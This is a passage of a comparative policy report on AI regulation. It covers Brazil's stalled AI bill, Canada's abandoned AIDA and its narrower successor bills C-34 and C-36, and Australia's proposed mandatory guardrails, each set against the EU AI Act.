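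Brazil's high-risk list resembles the EU's. It includes hiring and dismissal, student selection, access to essential services, emergency calls, border control and help for judges in applying the law. It also includes medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles, which the EU regulates mainly through its product laws. The jurists had listed credit scoring, as the EU does, but the Senate's text does not name it.

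Gomes, the rapporteur, insisted that regulators should be able to add uses to the list. He argued that a closed list would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to industries whose risky uses nobody had thought to include (minutes of the committee's final meeting, Senado Federal, *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial*, 2024). To limit the regulators' discretion, he added a requirement that they give reasons for each addition.

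The Senate updated some of the European material. Its text has separate duties for general-purpose and generative AI with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The EU settled its rules on such models a year after the jurists finished, so the committee must have followed at least some of the later European debate. The Senate also kept separate roles for developers, distributors and "applicators", the businesses that use a system. South Korea's law merges these roles.

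### What comes from Brazilian law

The AI Act is built largely like a product safety law and puts most duties on the company that makes the system. The Brazilian bill focuses more on the people a system affects. Anyone dealing with an AI system would have a right to know they are doing so, and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination, including indirect discrimination by a rule that looks neutral. For high-risk systems, people could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask a human to review it.

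These rights build on Brazil's data protection law, which already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means. The law originally required a human to carry out the review, but the government removed that requirement soon after the law passed. The AI bill would restore it for high-risk systems. Companies could still invoke trade secrets against a request for an explanation, and all three high-risk rights would depend on what is technically feasible.

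The impact assessment serves some of the same purposes as Europe's conformity assessment. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the company responsible would have to examine the system's risks and benefits for basic rights, decide how to reduce the harm, and judge whether those measures work. Letting each company choose its own method is cheaper than requiring compliance with detailed technical standards, and Brazil would not have to wait for standards bodies to write them, but regulators may find the results hard to compare.

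On liability, the bill relies mostly on existing law. Consumers harmed by an AI system would sue under the Consumer Defence Code of 1990, which generally makes suppliers liable for defective products and services without proof of fault. Other victims would use the civil code. If a system's workings made a claim too hard to prove, the judge would shift the burden of proof to the defendant, as Brazilian consumer law has allowed for decades. The jurists' draft went further and made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault in every case. The AI Act has no rules on compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability.

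The maximum fine also has a domestic source. It is the same as in Brazil's data protection law, and far larger than South Korea's.

This is good evidence that the drafters fitted a European design to Brazilian institutions, since Brazilian courts know how to shift a burden of proof and Brazilian companies already know the scale of fines. It is weaker evidence of learning, because the drafters needed to know only Brazilian law to adapt the design this way.

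### Payment for training material

The newest part of the bill concerns copyright. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they used, and rights holders could refuse to let commercial developers use theirs. Developers that used protected works would have to pay for them, and rights holders could negotiate alone or collectively. Research institutions, libraries and some other non-commercial users would be exempt.

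European law protects authors less than Brazil's bill would. Since 2019, EU copyright law has generally allowed companies to collect and analyse works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such opt-outs but creates no right to payment.

Famous artists supported the proposal. The singer Marisa Monte called for clear copyright rules, and Milton Nascimento, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actress Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to the senators. At the committee's meeting on 5 December, Senator Humberto Costa argued that creative work is an input to production, like iron in metalworking, and that a company should not be able to take it without paying the people who made it.

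Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill because the subject was complex and needed its own detailed analysis. Gomes kept the chapter but, according to the minutes, revised it to balance the interests of the industries involved. Rogério was partly right, since copyright has little to do with levels of risk. But without the chapter, the bill would probably have lost some of its most visible supporters.

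The harder problem is making foreign developers pay. Most large models are trained abroad, and a developer could argue that Brazilian law does not govern what happened there. When the Chamber held hearings on the bill in 2025, one unsettled choice was whether to charge for training or for commercial use, according to Data Privacy Brasil's report on the hearings, *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025). A charge on commercial use would be harder to avoid, because the customers are in Brazil wherever the model was trained. A developer could still withhold a product if the charge exceeded what the Brazilian market was worth to it.

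Brazil would be among the first to impose this duty, and its legislators cannot turn to the AI Act for evidence about it. The duty was still in the bill in November 2026, when Caldero (2026) covered it in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* for the Rio Times.

### What senators took out

By the time the committee voted, its members had submitted 198 amendments, and the bill had become milder in several stages. In mid-2024 Gomes dropped the idea of a single central regulator, which businesses in several industries had resisted. On 28 November the rapporteur removed protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, according to Zanatta and Rielli. The protections had addressed mass layoffs and given workers a role in preparing impact assessments.

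The committee also made the preliminary assessment voluntary. In this step, a company determines whether its system is high-risk before selling or using it. Gomes said the committee made the change out of respect for economic freedom. The duties for high-risk systems would still apply, but a company that never checked its system could more easily overlook them. The Brazilian bill is looser here than South Korea's law, which requires companies to check.

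The most disputed change concerned social media. An earlier version classed AI used by internet applications as high-risk, including the algorithms that choose what users see. Several senators proposed deleting this, and on 5 December the rapporteur, Gomes, agreed. Gomes told the committee that the provision was too generic, which could harm important industries and freedom of expression. Gomes also removed threats to the democratic process and to the integrity of information from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses.

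Senators from the governing Workers' Party objected but still supported the bill. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said he would challenge two of the free-speech amendments in the full Senate. Costa thought the dispute over information was artificial, because the bill regulated makers of AI systems, not people who spread false stories.

This change brought the bill closer to the AI Act. The European Parliament had wanted to put the recommendation algorithms of the largest social networks on the high-risk list, but negotiators left them off. The EU could leave them off because another law, the Digital Services Act, already required those companies to assess the risks of their algorithms. Brazil had no such law in December 2024, so its users lacked this protection even though the two texts were alike on this point. Brazil's own bill on online platforms had collapsed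 the year before, after opponents called it censorship.

Gomes justified these changes to the committee by citing economic freedom, legal certainty and free speech, not results in Europe. The rapporteur also thanked the federations of banks and of São Paulo industry, along with a coalition of digital rights groups, for their support. Some of the changes may have been sensible, but they look like the result of domestic bargaining. Critics thought the government had taken part. A commentary in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, called it strange that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was calling for AI governance at the G20 while his government helped to dismantle the bill.

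Senators also had reasons to hurry. Randolfe Rodrigues hoped the law would be a pioneer and a model for the world, which it could hardly be if Brazil waited to see how the EU fared. Gomes did allow for some later learning by including a clause that requires the new regulatory system to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

### Who may create a regulator

The Senate's text would set up a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). Existing regulators, such as those for telecoms, health products and banking, would apply the law in their own industries, and a coordinating authority would cover activities that have no regulator. The data protection authority, the ANPD, argued in May 2024 that it was the best candidate for the coordinating role.

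This part of the bill was open to constitutional challenge because a senator had introduced it. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may introduce a bill that creates federal public bodies or changes their functions. Lawyers call a breach of this rule a defect of initiative, and the Supreme Court has held that the president cannot cure it by signing the bill. A company fined under the AI law could therefore have asked a court to strike down the regulator's powers.

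The same problem led President Michel Temer to veto the part of Brazil's data protection law that created the ANPD in 2018. He then set up the authority by a separate measure.

The executive took the same route with AI, but waited almost a year after the Senate's vote. Its Bill 6237/2025 reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which advises on internet policy, explained that the government wanted to avoid a defect of initiative. The new bill creates a very similar system and formally makes the ANPD its coordinator.

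Presidência da República's *Institui o Sistema Nacional para Desenvolvimento, Regulação e Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) would also change who is in charge by placing a Brazilian Council for AI at the top. The council would consist of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD, so ministers could hold five of the six seats on the body that sets and supervises national AI policy. This may help coordinate the government, but it gives politicians a stronger position than the ANPD's role as coordinator would suggest. The deputies now had two connected bills to agree on.

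### The missed votes

In 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed with its rapporteur for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, that Ribeiro would deliver a report on 19 May and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. Neither happened. The law firm TozziniFreire, in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), attributes this to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching elections.

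On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026), the reasons given to reporters were that Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate. Agreement with the Senate matters because it must vote on any changes the deputies make. By mid-July Congress had put the decision off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, as Senado Notícias reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

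The columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. According to Leitão, the companies want to delay the vote as long as possible and, if they cannot stop it, have the difficult subjects left to later regulation. Most of the column's examples concern another bill, on competition in digital markets, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI bill. A US trade investigation into Brazil's digital policies gave deputies another reason for caution.

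On 23 November, Leitão described the AI bill as stalled, and Brazil still had no general AI law at the start of December 2026. The bill will not lapse when the Chamber's term ends early in 2027, because the Chamber's rules preserve bills that come from the Senate. But the special committee examining it will be dissolved, and the next Chamber will have to decide how to continue.

### Rules from other regulators

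Brazilians were not entirely without AI rules during the delay. TozziniFreire describes several that regulators issued under their existing powers:

- The telecoms regulator, Anatel, adopted eight binding principles in April 2025, including non-discrimination and transparency. They cover operators that use AI for customer service, fraud detection or running their networks.
- The Federal Council of Medicine issued a resolution in February 2026 that took effect on 26 August. It leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment with the doctor, and it forbids AI systems to give patients a diagnosis directly.
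- The securities regulator created a technology division in July 2026, which will write guidelines on AI among other tasks.

The electoral court also had its own AI requirements for the 2026 campaign. In June the Chamber's science committee approved a narrower bill on consumer rights, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

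The ANPD runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Three companies are taking part, testing a security tool for AI agents, a railway management system and a medical assistant. The first cycle began in March 2026, and the ANPD published its first findings on 2 July. These were mostly about how to organise such tests, including how to improve communication between the companies and the university centre involved.

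These measures leave large gaps. Patients have gained a specific protection, but job applicants rejected by a hiring tool still depend on general data protection and discrimination law. Three companies are too few to show what high-risk duties would cost the rest of the economy. The sandbox may still be useful, because it gives the ANPD practical experience before it has to enforce an AI law.

### Whether deputies used the extra time to learn

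The Chamber had a good opportunity to look at European results when its special committee held twelve hearings between May and September 2025. The first subject in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) was the advantages and disadvantages of possible approaches to regulation. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, companies supplied about a third of the speakers, more than any other group.

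The hearings left deputies to decide whether to create a new regulator or strengthen existing ones, how to grade risk, and whether to regulate the underlying models or the products built on them. Speakers illustrated that last choice by asking whether a law should govern the engine or the car. They also raised subjects the Senate had barely discussed, such as shared computing infrastructure and the role of state governments.

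Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian path, distinct from American self-regulation and from a more centralised European model. Calling the European model more centralised is not entirely fair to the EU, because national authorities enforce much of the AI Act. The conclusion compares the designs of the models, and the summary of the findings mentions no evidence about how any European rule had worked.

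Some evidence existed by the last hearing, on 30 September 2025. The EU's first duties already applied, and its standards bodies had missed their deadlines. But the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus seven weeks after the hearing, so the speakers could not have discussed the delay to the high-risk duties, which was the most important development for Brazil's bill.

The deputies have had a year since then to take it into account, and Ribeiro's report would be the place to do so. If the report delayed some of Brazil's high-risk duties and cited the shortage of European standards, that would be an example of learning from how a foreign law was carried out. Ribeiro had not delivered the report by August 2026, and the explanations Motta gave in June concerned procedure and politics.

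So far the delay looks much more like a postponed decision than a deliberate wait for evidence. Brazil has lost nearly two years in which its law might have been taking effect, and its deputies have not shown that they used the time to study Europe. They could still do so, but the EU's high-risk duties will produce no results before 2028.

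## Canada's failed bill and the narrower laws that followed

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) on 16 June 2022, fourteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act and about two years before the EU adopted it. Canadian drafters could therefore learn only from the draft and the arguments about it. The law firm BLG (2022) thought the European text might have inspired AIDA to some extent.

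AIDA was one of three parts of Bill C-27. The other two would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law and set up a data protection tribunal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Putting them in one bill tied the privacy reform to the fate of the AI law.

### A bill without its main definition

AIDA put its main duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. The original wording, reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), left the government to set the criteria for "high-impact" later by regulation, so a company selling hiring software could not tell from the bill whether the duties applied to it.

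If they did, the company would have had to keep records, monitor the system and disclose information about it. The government could have ordered it to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Blakes' *Federal Government Proposes New Law* points out that the bill also left the size of its administrative penalties to regulations. The bill itself capped fines for offences at C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue and made some reckless uses of AI a crime.

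Regulations have an advantage for a fast-moving technology because a cabinet can change them more quickly than a parliament can amend a statute. But the government was asking Parliament to approve heavy penalties without knowing who would face them. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a list of high-risk uses, so the Canadian drafters had a model for the list their bill lacked. Within eighteen months the government had written its own list.

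### Objections to the process, the regulator and the gaps

Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, names the professors Teresa Scassa and Michael Geist among the bill's many critics, along with witnesses before the House of Commons industry committee. Critics commonly complained that the government had drafted AIDA without a public consultation. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, responded in November 2023 by sending the committee a list of meetings, which he said would show how many the government had held and how varied they were (Champagne, 2023). A week later he thanked stakeholders for their feedback "since tabling C-27". That wording gives the critics some support, because people who comment on a finished bill can react to its design but had no part in choosing it.

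Some groups wanted AIDA taken out of the bill. In a collective letter, the civil liberties coalition ICLMG (2023) argued that the government would not have to start from nothing and could produce a much better AI law by 2025, when its own department expected AIDA to take effect. Withdrawing AIDA would also give the committee time for the bill's privacy parts, which had their own problems.

Critics objected that the regulator would not be independent. AIDA gave most enforcement powers to the innovation minister, whose department also promotes the AI industry. The bill provided for an AI and Data Commissioner but gave the post no clear role.

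AIDA also had gaps in coverage. It did not apply to the government's own use of AI. It defined harm as an individual's physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. A system that degraded public debate without injuring anyone in particular would have caused no harm under this definition.

### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023 Champagne gave the committee the text of the government's amendments, according to the law firm bulletin *Bill C-27* (Fasken, 2023). The accompanying guide from the minister's department, ISED (2023), says the most consistent request had been for more clarity.

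The amendments replaced the missing definition with seven classes of high-impact use:

- employment decisions, from hiring to dismissal
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order
- identifying people by biometric data, or judging their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which other rules already covered
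- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- police work

The cabinet could change the list by regulation after considering factors including human rights and whether another law already dealt with the problem. The amendments also gave separate duties to companies that develop a model, put a system on the market or operate a system. South Korea's law later merged these roles.

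ISED said several changes were meant to align with the EU. Duties would begin when a company put a system on the market, as in the AI Act, not during research. A company that substantially changed a system would become responsible for the new version. Companies would need a written accountability framework, which ISED compared to the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Canada followed the OECD's definition of an AI system, which it had helped negotiate.

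ISED gave a commercial reason for this. Businesses had warned about the cost of conflicting definitions, and the guide calls alignment crucial for compatibility with major trading partners. It also concedes that there was no international consensus on the key concepts in June 2022, in effect admitting that moving early had put Canada at a disadvantage. None of this drew on results in Europe. Canada was aligning itself with a text that was still changing, as EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act less than two weeks after Champagne's letter.

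The changes only partly strengthened the regulator. The Commissioner gained the power to investigate and audit companies, and could refuse a minister's request for an audit by giving written reasons. But the office stayed inside ISED, the minister kept the power to order a company to fix or withdraw a system, and the minister would take over the Commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant.

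### Whether AIDA was stricter than the AI Act

Canadian technology companies often said that the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was "potentially even more restrictive than the EU AI Act", according to Ariel Laver, a lawyer at Fasken quoted in Mach (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*, a report for Canadian Lawyer. Laver thought a middle power would struggle to keep AI developers if it had the strictest law.

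Nobody can test the claim against the 2022 version, because so much of it was missing. The amended text is specific enough to compare:

| Subject | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No list; criminal offences for reckless deployment and for using unlawfully obtained data | Eight at adoption, nine now |
| Uses with heavy duties | Seven broad classes, including decisions about services and the ranking of social media posts | A more detailed list, plus AI in certain regulated products |
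| Check before selling a hiring tool | The company's own assessment and tests | The company's own conformity assessment |
| General-purpose systems | Risk assessment, testing and review by an outside assessor for all of them | Documentation for most; risk assessment for the most advanced |
| After serious harm | The operator must stop the system until it has added safeguards | Companies must report; business users must suspend a high-risk system they have reason to think dangerous |
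| Government's own use of AI | Outside the law | Mostly within the law |
| Highest fine | C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The industry was right about general-purpose systems. AIDA defined them as systems designed for use in many fields, with no compute threshold and no exemption for small developers. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess the harm from every reasonably foreseeable use, test its safeguards and hire a qualified third party to confirm that it had complied. If a later change created different risks, the law would have treated the system as new and required another outside assessment. This would have been a heavy burden on companies that update their models every few months. The AI Act has no such requirement, even for the most advanced models.

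The duty to stop operating was also severe, as it would have applied whenever a system's use had led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm. Read literally, the duty would have required the operator of a chatbot that had contributed to one user's death to switch off the whole service until it had improved the safeguards.

AIDA's class for services was also broad, and an industry letter of March 2024, *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), objected to it. An app that used AI to set the price of a taxi ride would apparently have counted as high-impact. ISED answered that obligations would scale with risk, so a low-risk use would need little work. The EU's list for services is narrower and names credit scoring, some insurance pricing and access to essential services.

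But AIDA was laxer than the EU's law in other respects. It classed emotion recognition at work as high-impact, whereas the EU bans most of it. None of AIDA's seven high-impact classes covered critical infrastructure. Public bodies had no duties under it when they used AI, although their private suppliers had some. Its maximum fine was also lower.

So AIDA was stricter for a company like Cohere, the Canadian developer of language models, and probably for social media platforms, but not overall. Even the strict parts depended on rules that nobody had written, since most of the duties were to apply "in accordance with the regulations". Those regulations could have made the outside assessment a formality or a serious obstacle, and companies had reason to object to that uncertainty.

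### Why the bill was still unfinished in January 2025

C-27 passed second reading and went to the industry committee in April 2023. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was about to step down, had Parliament prorogued, which ended the committee's study and the bill (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*, 2026). Prorogation ends every unfinished government bill, so AIDA's failure is not in itself evidence that Parliament had rejected it.

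The bill was still in committee more than twenty months after it arrived because of its own problems. The government had in effect rewritten AIDA halfway through the committee's study. Champagne called the amendments "substantial and interlinked" and asked members to review them as a whole, so witnesses were commenting on a different law from the one Parliament had debated. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that industry had too few opportunities to comment on the new text. The Liberals also lacked a majority and needed opposition votes.

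Champagne kept pressing for speed, warning in his November 2023 letter that without AIDA, AI would go unregulated in Canada for many more years and the uncertainty would put off investors. ITIF's *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024) called this urgency exaggerated and predicted that compliance costs would raise software prices and so reduce the production and use of AI in Canada. Canada still has no general AI law, so Champagne was right at least about the delay.

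Prorogation ended the AIDA bill, but the Liberals could have introduced it again after winning the election of April 2025. They gave up the policy when Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, promised not to reintroduce it.

### Solomon's change of direction

Soon after taking office, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit from AI, according to Global News' *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will analyze impact on jobs* (2026). The government appointed a task force to advise on a national strategy, but critics said the task force leaned too heavily on the technology industry. Officials used AI to sort more than 11,000 comments from a public consultation. Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025 but missed that date, which he later attributed to AI's changing effects and continuing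 consultations.

Prime Minister Mark Carney presented the strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. It is a five-year plan of about 50 pages, and most of it concerns growth: computing infrastructure, a public supercomputer, AI training, help for small businesses adopting AI, and up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people. Schmitz (2026), in *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*, quotes its call for "a safety-first approach grounded in law". The legal commitments, which cover consumer privacy, online safety and election protection, are narrower than this phrase suggests. The government also promised a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and more testing by Canada's safety institute.

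The strategy contains no plan for a general AI law. Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) reads this as a preference for targeted tools over a single statute that would have to fit very different industries. Miller Thomson (2026), another law firm, considers the result closer to the American approach than to the European one. Max Jarvie, a lawyer Mach interviewed, thought the government had deliberately left a gap in the rules for AI development to keep Canada at the forefront, and would deal with harms after they occurred.

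Canada still relies on a voluntary code for AI developers from the previous government, which resembles parts of AIDA. Osman (2026), in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit*, counts 46 signatories, including Cohere and IBM. Solomon said the code would stay in place to encourage a culture of responsibility. That same month, the government justified its online safety bill partly by saying that voluntary action by digital services had not kept pace with online harms (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026)). The government did not explain why voluntary action should work better for AI developers.

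### Bill C-34 and chatbots

By mid-June 2026 the government had four narrower bills before Parliament. Two dealt with deepfakes, in elections and in sexual abuse. The other two were Bill C-34, on online safety, and Bill C-36, on privacy.

Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, would be among the first Canadian statutes to put safety duties directly on companies that run AI chatbots, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). A company running a major chatbot would have to address harmful content and harmful behaviour by the chatbot, intervene when a user is in crisis, give users a way to report problems, keep records and have a digital safety plan. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties, with penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Fines for offences, such as disobeying the Commission, could reach C$20 million or 5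 per cent (Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026)).

Fasken's bulletin on the strategy compares these rules to what AIDA would have done for chatbots. Both would require companies to manage risks and keep records, but AIDA would have applied to a general-purpose system regardless of how customers used it, and would have required an outside assessment before release. C-34 covers a type of service and mainly aims to protect its users, especially children. A company that builds a model for banks or hospitals and runs no public chatbot would have had duties under AIDA but would probably have none under C-34.

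Most of the public argument about C-34 has concerned a different provision, which bars people under 16 from holding social media accounts. A platform can get an exemption once the Commission approves its safety plan. But the Commission does not exist yet, and a Conservative member cited in the House a government estimate that setting it up and writing the rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) therefore describes the policy as banning first and exempting later, if at all. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the heritage committee to delay the ban until the Commission can review the plans.

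The bill also leaves important questions to later regulations, which was AIDA's most criticised feature. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes the scope of the bill's obligations as largely unknown until the government writes those regulations. Geist counts dozens of important questions left open. One member of Parliament defended the approach by saying that a bill answering all of them would run to 1,500 pages.

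C-34 has advanced further than C-36. Members debated it in October 2026, and committee hearings began in mid-November. As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals now have a majority, so C-34 is much less likely to stall than C-27 was.

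### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

Solomon introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. It is the third attempt in six years to replace Canada's private-sector privacy law, which dates from about 2000 (Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026)). It contains the privacy reform without AIDA, much as civil society groups had requested in their 2023 letter.

Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) describes the bill's provisions on automated decision-making as new rights for individuals. Penalties would reach C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, and C$25 million or 5 per cent for certain offences, according to the law firm Gowling WLG (2026). The higher figures match AIDA's.

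Privacy rights would cover part of what AIDA would have covered. If software rejects a job applicant, a privacy law can apply to the employer, because the employer used the applicant's personal data. AIDA would also have required the software's maker to assess it for bias and test its safeguards before selling it. These checks matter because applicants seldom know enough to suspect a biased tool, so a right that depends on complaints will miss many cases.

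Applicants may wait a long time even for this, as Parliament Audit reports that the law is not expected to take effect until about 2030. The official record of the bill, the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed it at second reading in the summer, with no debate held, and it appears to have gone no further by early December. Until the bill passes, Canadians must rely on the existing privacy law, human rights law and provincial rules.

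C-36 has also revived the argument about independence. The new digital safety regulator would enforce the bill, instead of the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government. In *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), the campaign group OpenMedia objects that the regulator would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Critics made nearly the same complaint about AIDA and Champagne.

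### A lesson, or a change of priorities

The government had put privacy, a tribunal and AI into one bill, and none of the three passed. It then split the subjects into separate bills and started with harms that the public recognises, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that endanger children. Supporters can present this as a lesson from AIDA, and it looks like one, although a government in a hurry might have split the bills anyway.

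The government dropped AIDA's general duties on developers, the part that companies disliked most, but it did not apply the lessons of AIDA to the drafting of the later bills. AIDA's critics had asked for definitions in the statute and a regulator at arm's length from the minister, and C-34 and C-36 have drawn similar complaints on both points.

There is less evidence of a lesson from Europe. Solomon's remark about over-regulation came months before the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, so the EU's postponement cannot have prompted it. By the time of the strategy, Canadian officials knew that the EU was about to delay its high-risk duties. They could reasonably have cited the missing standards as a reason to avoid a general law, but the lawyers who analysed the strategy mention no such argument. Laver's point about middle powers concerned how strict Canada's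 law would be compared with its competitors', which is a reason to fear losing companies but not evidence of whether the European rules work.

A change of priorities explains more of the shift from AIDA to the strategy. In between, Canada gained a new prime minister and a minister, Solomon, whose title joined AI to "digital innovation", and Solomon announced the new direction before the consultation on it began. Pressure from Washington may also have contributed, since Canada dropped its digital services tax in mid-2025. Domestic events seem to account for C-34, since a turn towards industry alone would not have produced a bill with large fines for chatbot companies. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited the massacre at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, when defending it before the committee, and Solomon has said that distrust of AI needs an answer.

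Canada has not turned away from European law in general. In the same month that the government decided against a European-style AI law, the lawyers Mach interviewed expected the privacy reform to bring Canadian rules closer to the GDPR. Canada has had an EU adequacy decision for its commercial sector since 2001. The Commission could withdraw it if Canadian privacy law fell too far behind, but Canada risks no comparable loss by ignoring the AI Act.

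## Australia's dropped plan for mandatory guardrails

In September 2024, while Canada's AI bill was still in committee, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, drawing on both the Canadian bill and the EU's AI Act. It dropped the plan in December 2025, then in November 2026 announced binding rules for a much smaller group of companies.

The plan grew out of a public consultation in 2023. In January 2024 the government concluded that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough to prevent harm, and it appointed a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on binding rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the proposals in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The public had four weeks to respond, and by 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis,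 2024).

### What would count as high-risk

The department proposed two ways for AI to count as high-risk. The first depended on how people would use the system. An organisation would consider the risk to people's human rights, health and safety, and legal position, including access to housing or finance. It would also consider the risk to particular groups and to society. It would then judge how severe and widespread the harm could be.

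Under these principles, software that decides from a CV whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk. A rostering system that ignores an employee's caring duties might be too. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be, nor would face recognition that unlocks a phone.

The EU and the amended Canadian bill used lists instead. The department feared that a list would catch harmless uses and miss new ones, but it asked respondents whether they would prefer one. Principles create uncertainty, because a company has to judge how severe a possible harm would be and a regulator may later disagree. The first version of Canada's bill had drawn complaints about the same kind of uncertainty.

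The second category was general-purpose models. The department proposed to cover all of them, because nobody can foresee everything that customers will do with such a model. It adapted its definition from the Canadian bill and, like that bill, set no compute threshold, though it asked whether 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be suitable. The proposal was potentially much stricter than the AI Act's treatment of most general-purpose models, but the department asked whether some models should have fewer duties. It also asked which uses Australia should ban, but proposed no bans.

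### The guardrails and their European counterparts

| Proposed Australian guardrail | Closest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up and publish an accountability process | Quality management system | Australian organisations would have to publish theirs |
| 2. Identify and reduce risks | Risk management system | Little |
| 3. Protect systems and manage data quality | Data governance and cybersecurity | Australia adds Indigenous control over data |
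| 4. Test before release and monitor afterwards | Accuracy requirements and monitoring after sale | Little for high-risk uses |
| 5. Enable human oversight | Human oversight | Little |
| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, chatbots and synthetic content | Similar transparency rules | The EU's chatbot and labelling rules also cover low-risk systems |
| 7. Let affected people challenge a result | Explanation of some decisions; complaint to an authority | Australian organisations would need their own complaints process |
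| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Instructions for business users, who report risks back | Little |
| 9. Keep records for outside scrutiny | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Australia adds disclosure of the largest training runs to the government |
| 10. Carry out a conformity assessment | Conformity assessment | Australia left open who would do it, and wanted it repeated periodically |

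The overlap is close. The department named the matching European or Canadian provision for most of the guardrails and said it had drawn on both laws. The duty to disclose training runs followed President Biden's executive order. The local additions mostly concern First Nations people, whose art and cultural knowledge AI developers had used without consent.

The department expected rules compatible with these laws to lower costs for exporters, attract foreign investment and help prevent a race to the bottom between countries. These are reasons to adopt the same rules as other countries whether or not the rules work. The department's account of Europe was slightly out of date. It described the AI Act as awaiting publication, although it had been published in July, and said all the high-risk duties would start after 36 months, although those for listed uses were due after 24.

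### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The department set out three options rather than committing to a single statute. The main difference between them was whether a regulator could act against the company that built an AI system.

Under the first option, each ministry would add guardrails to its own laws. This resembled the approach of Britain's previous government, and the department thought it would let regulators learn as they went. But the work would be slow, and a regulator could require checks before sale only if its existing law allowed them, as Australia's law on medical products does.

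The second option was a framework law containing shared definitions and guardrails. These would take effect only once Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with the powers they already had. Companies would face more consistent rules, but the gaps between regulators would remain.

The third option was an Australian AI Act with an independent regulator. As in the Canadian bill, the Act would not apply where other laws, such as those on medical devices, already offered the same protection. If a hiring tool was biased, the first two options might reach only the employer, while an AI Act could require the developer to test the tool before selling it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources thought this option would give the most consistent coverage, but that it could cause duplication and that setting up a regulator would take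 time and money.

### The Productivity Commission's call for a pause

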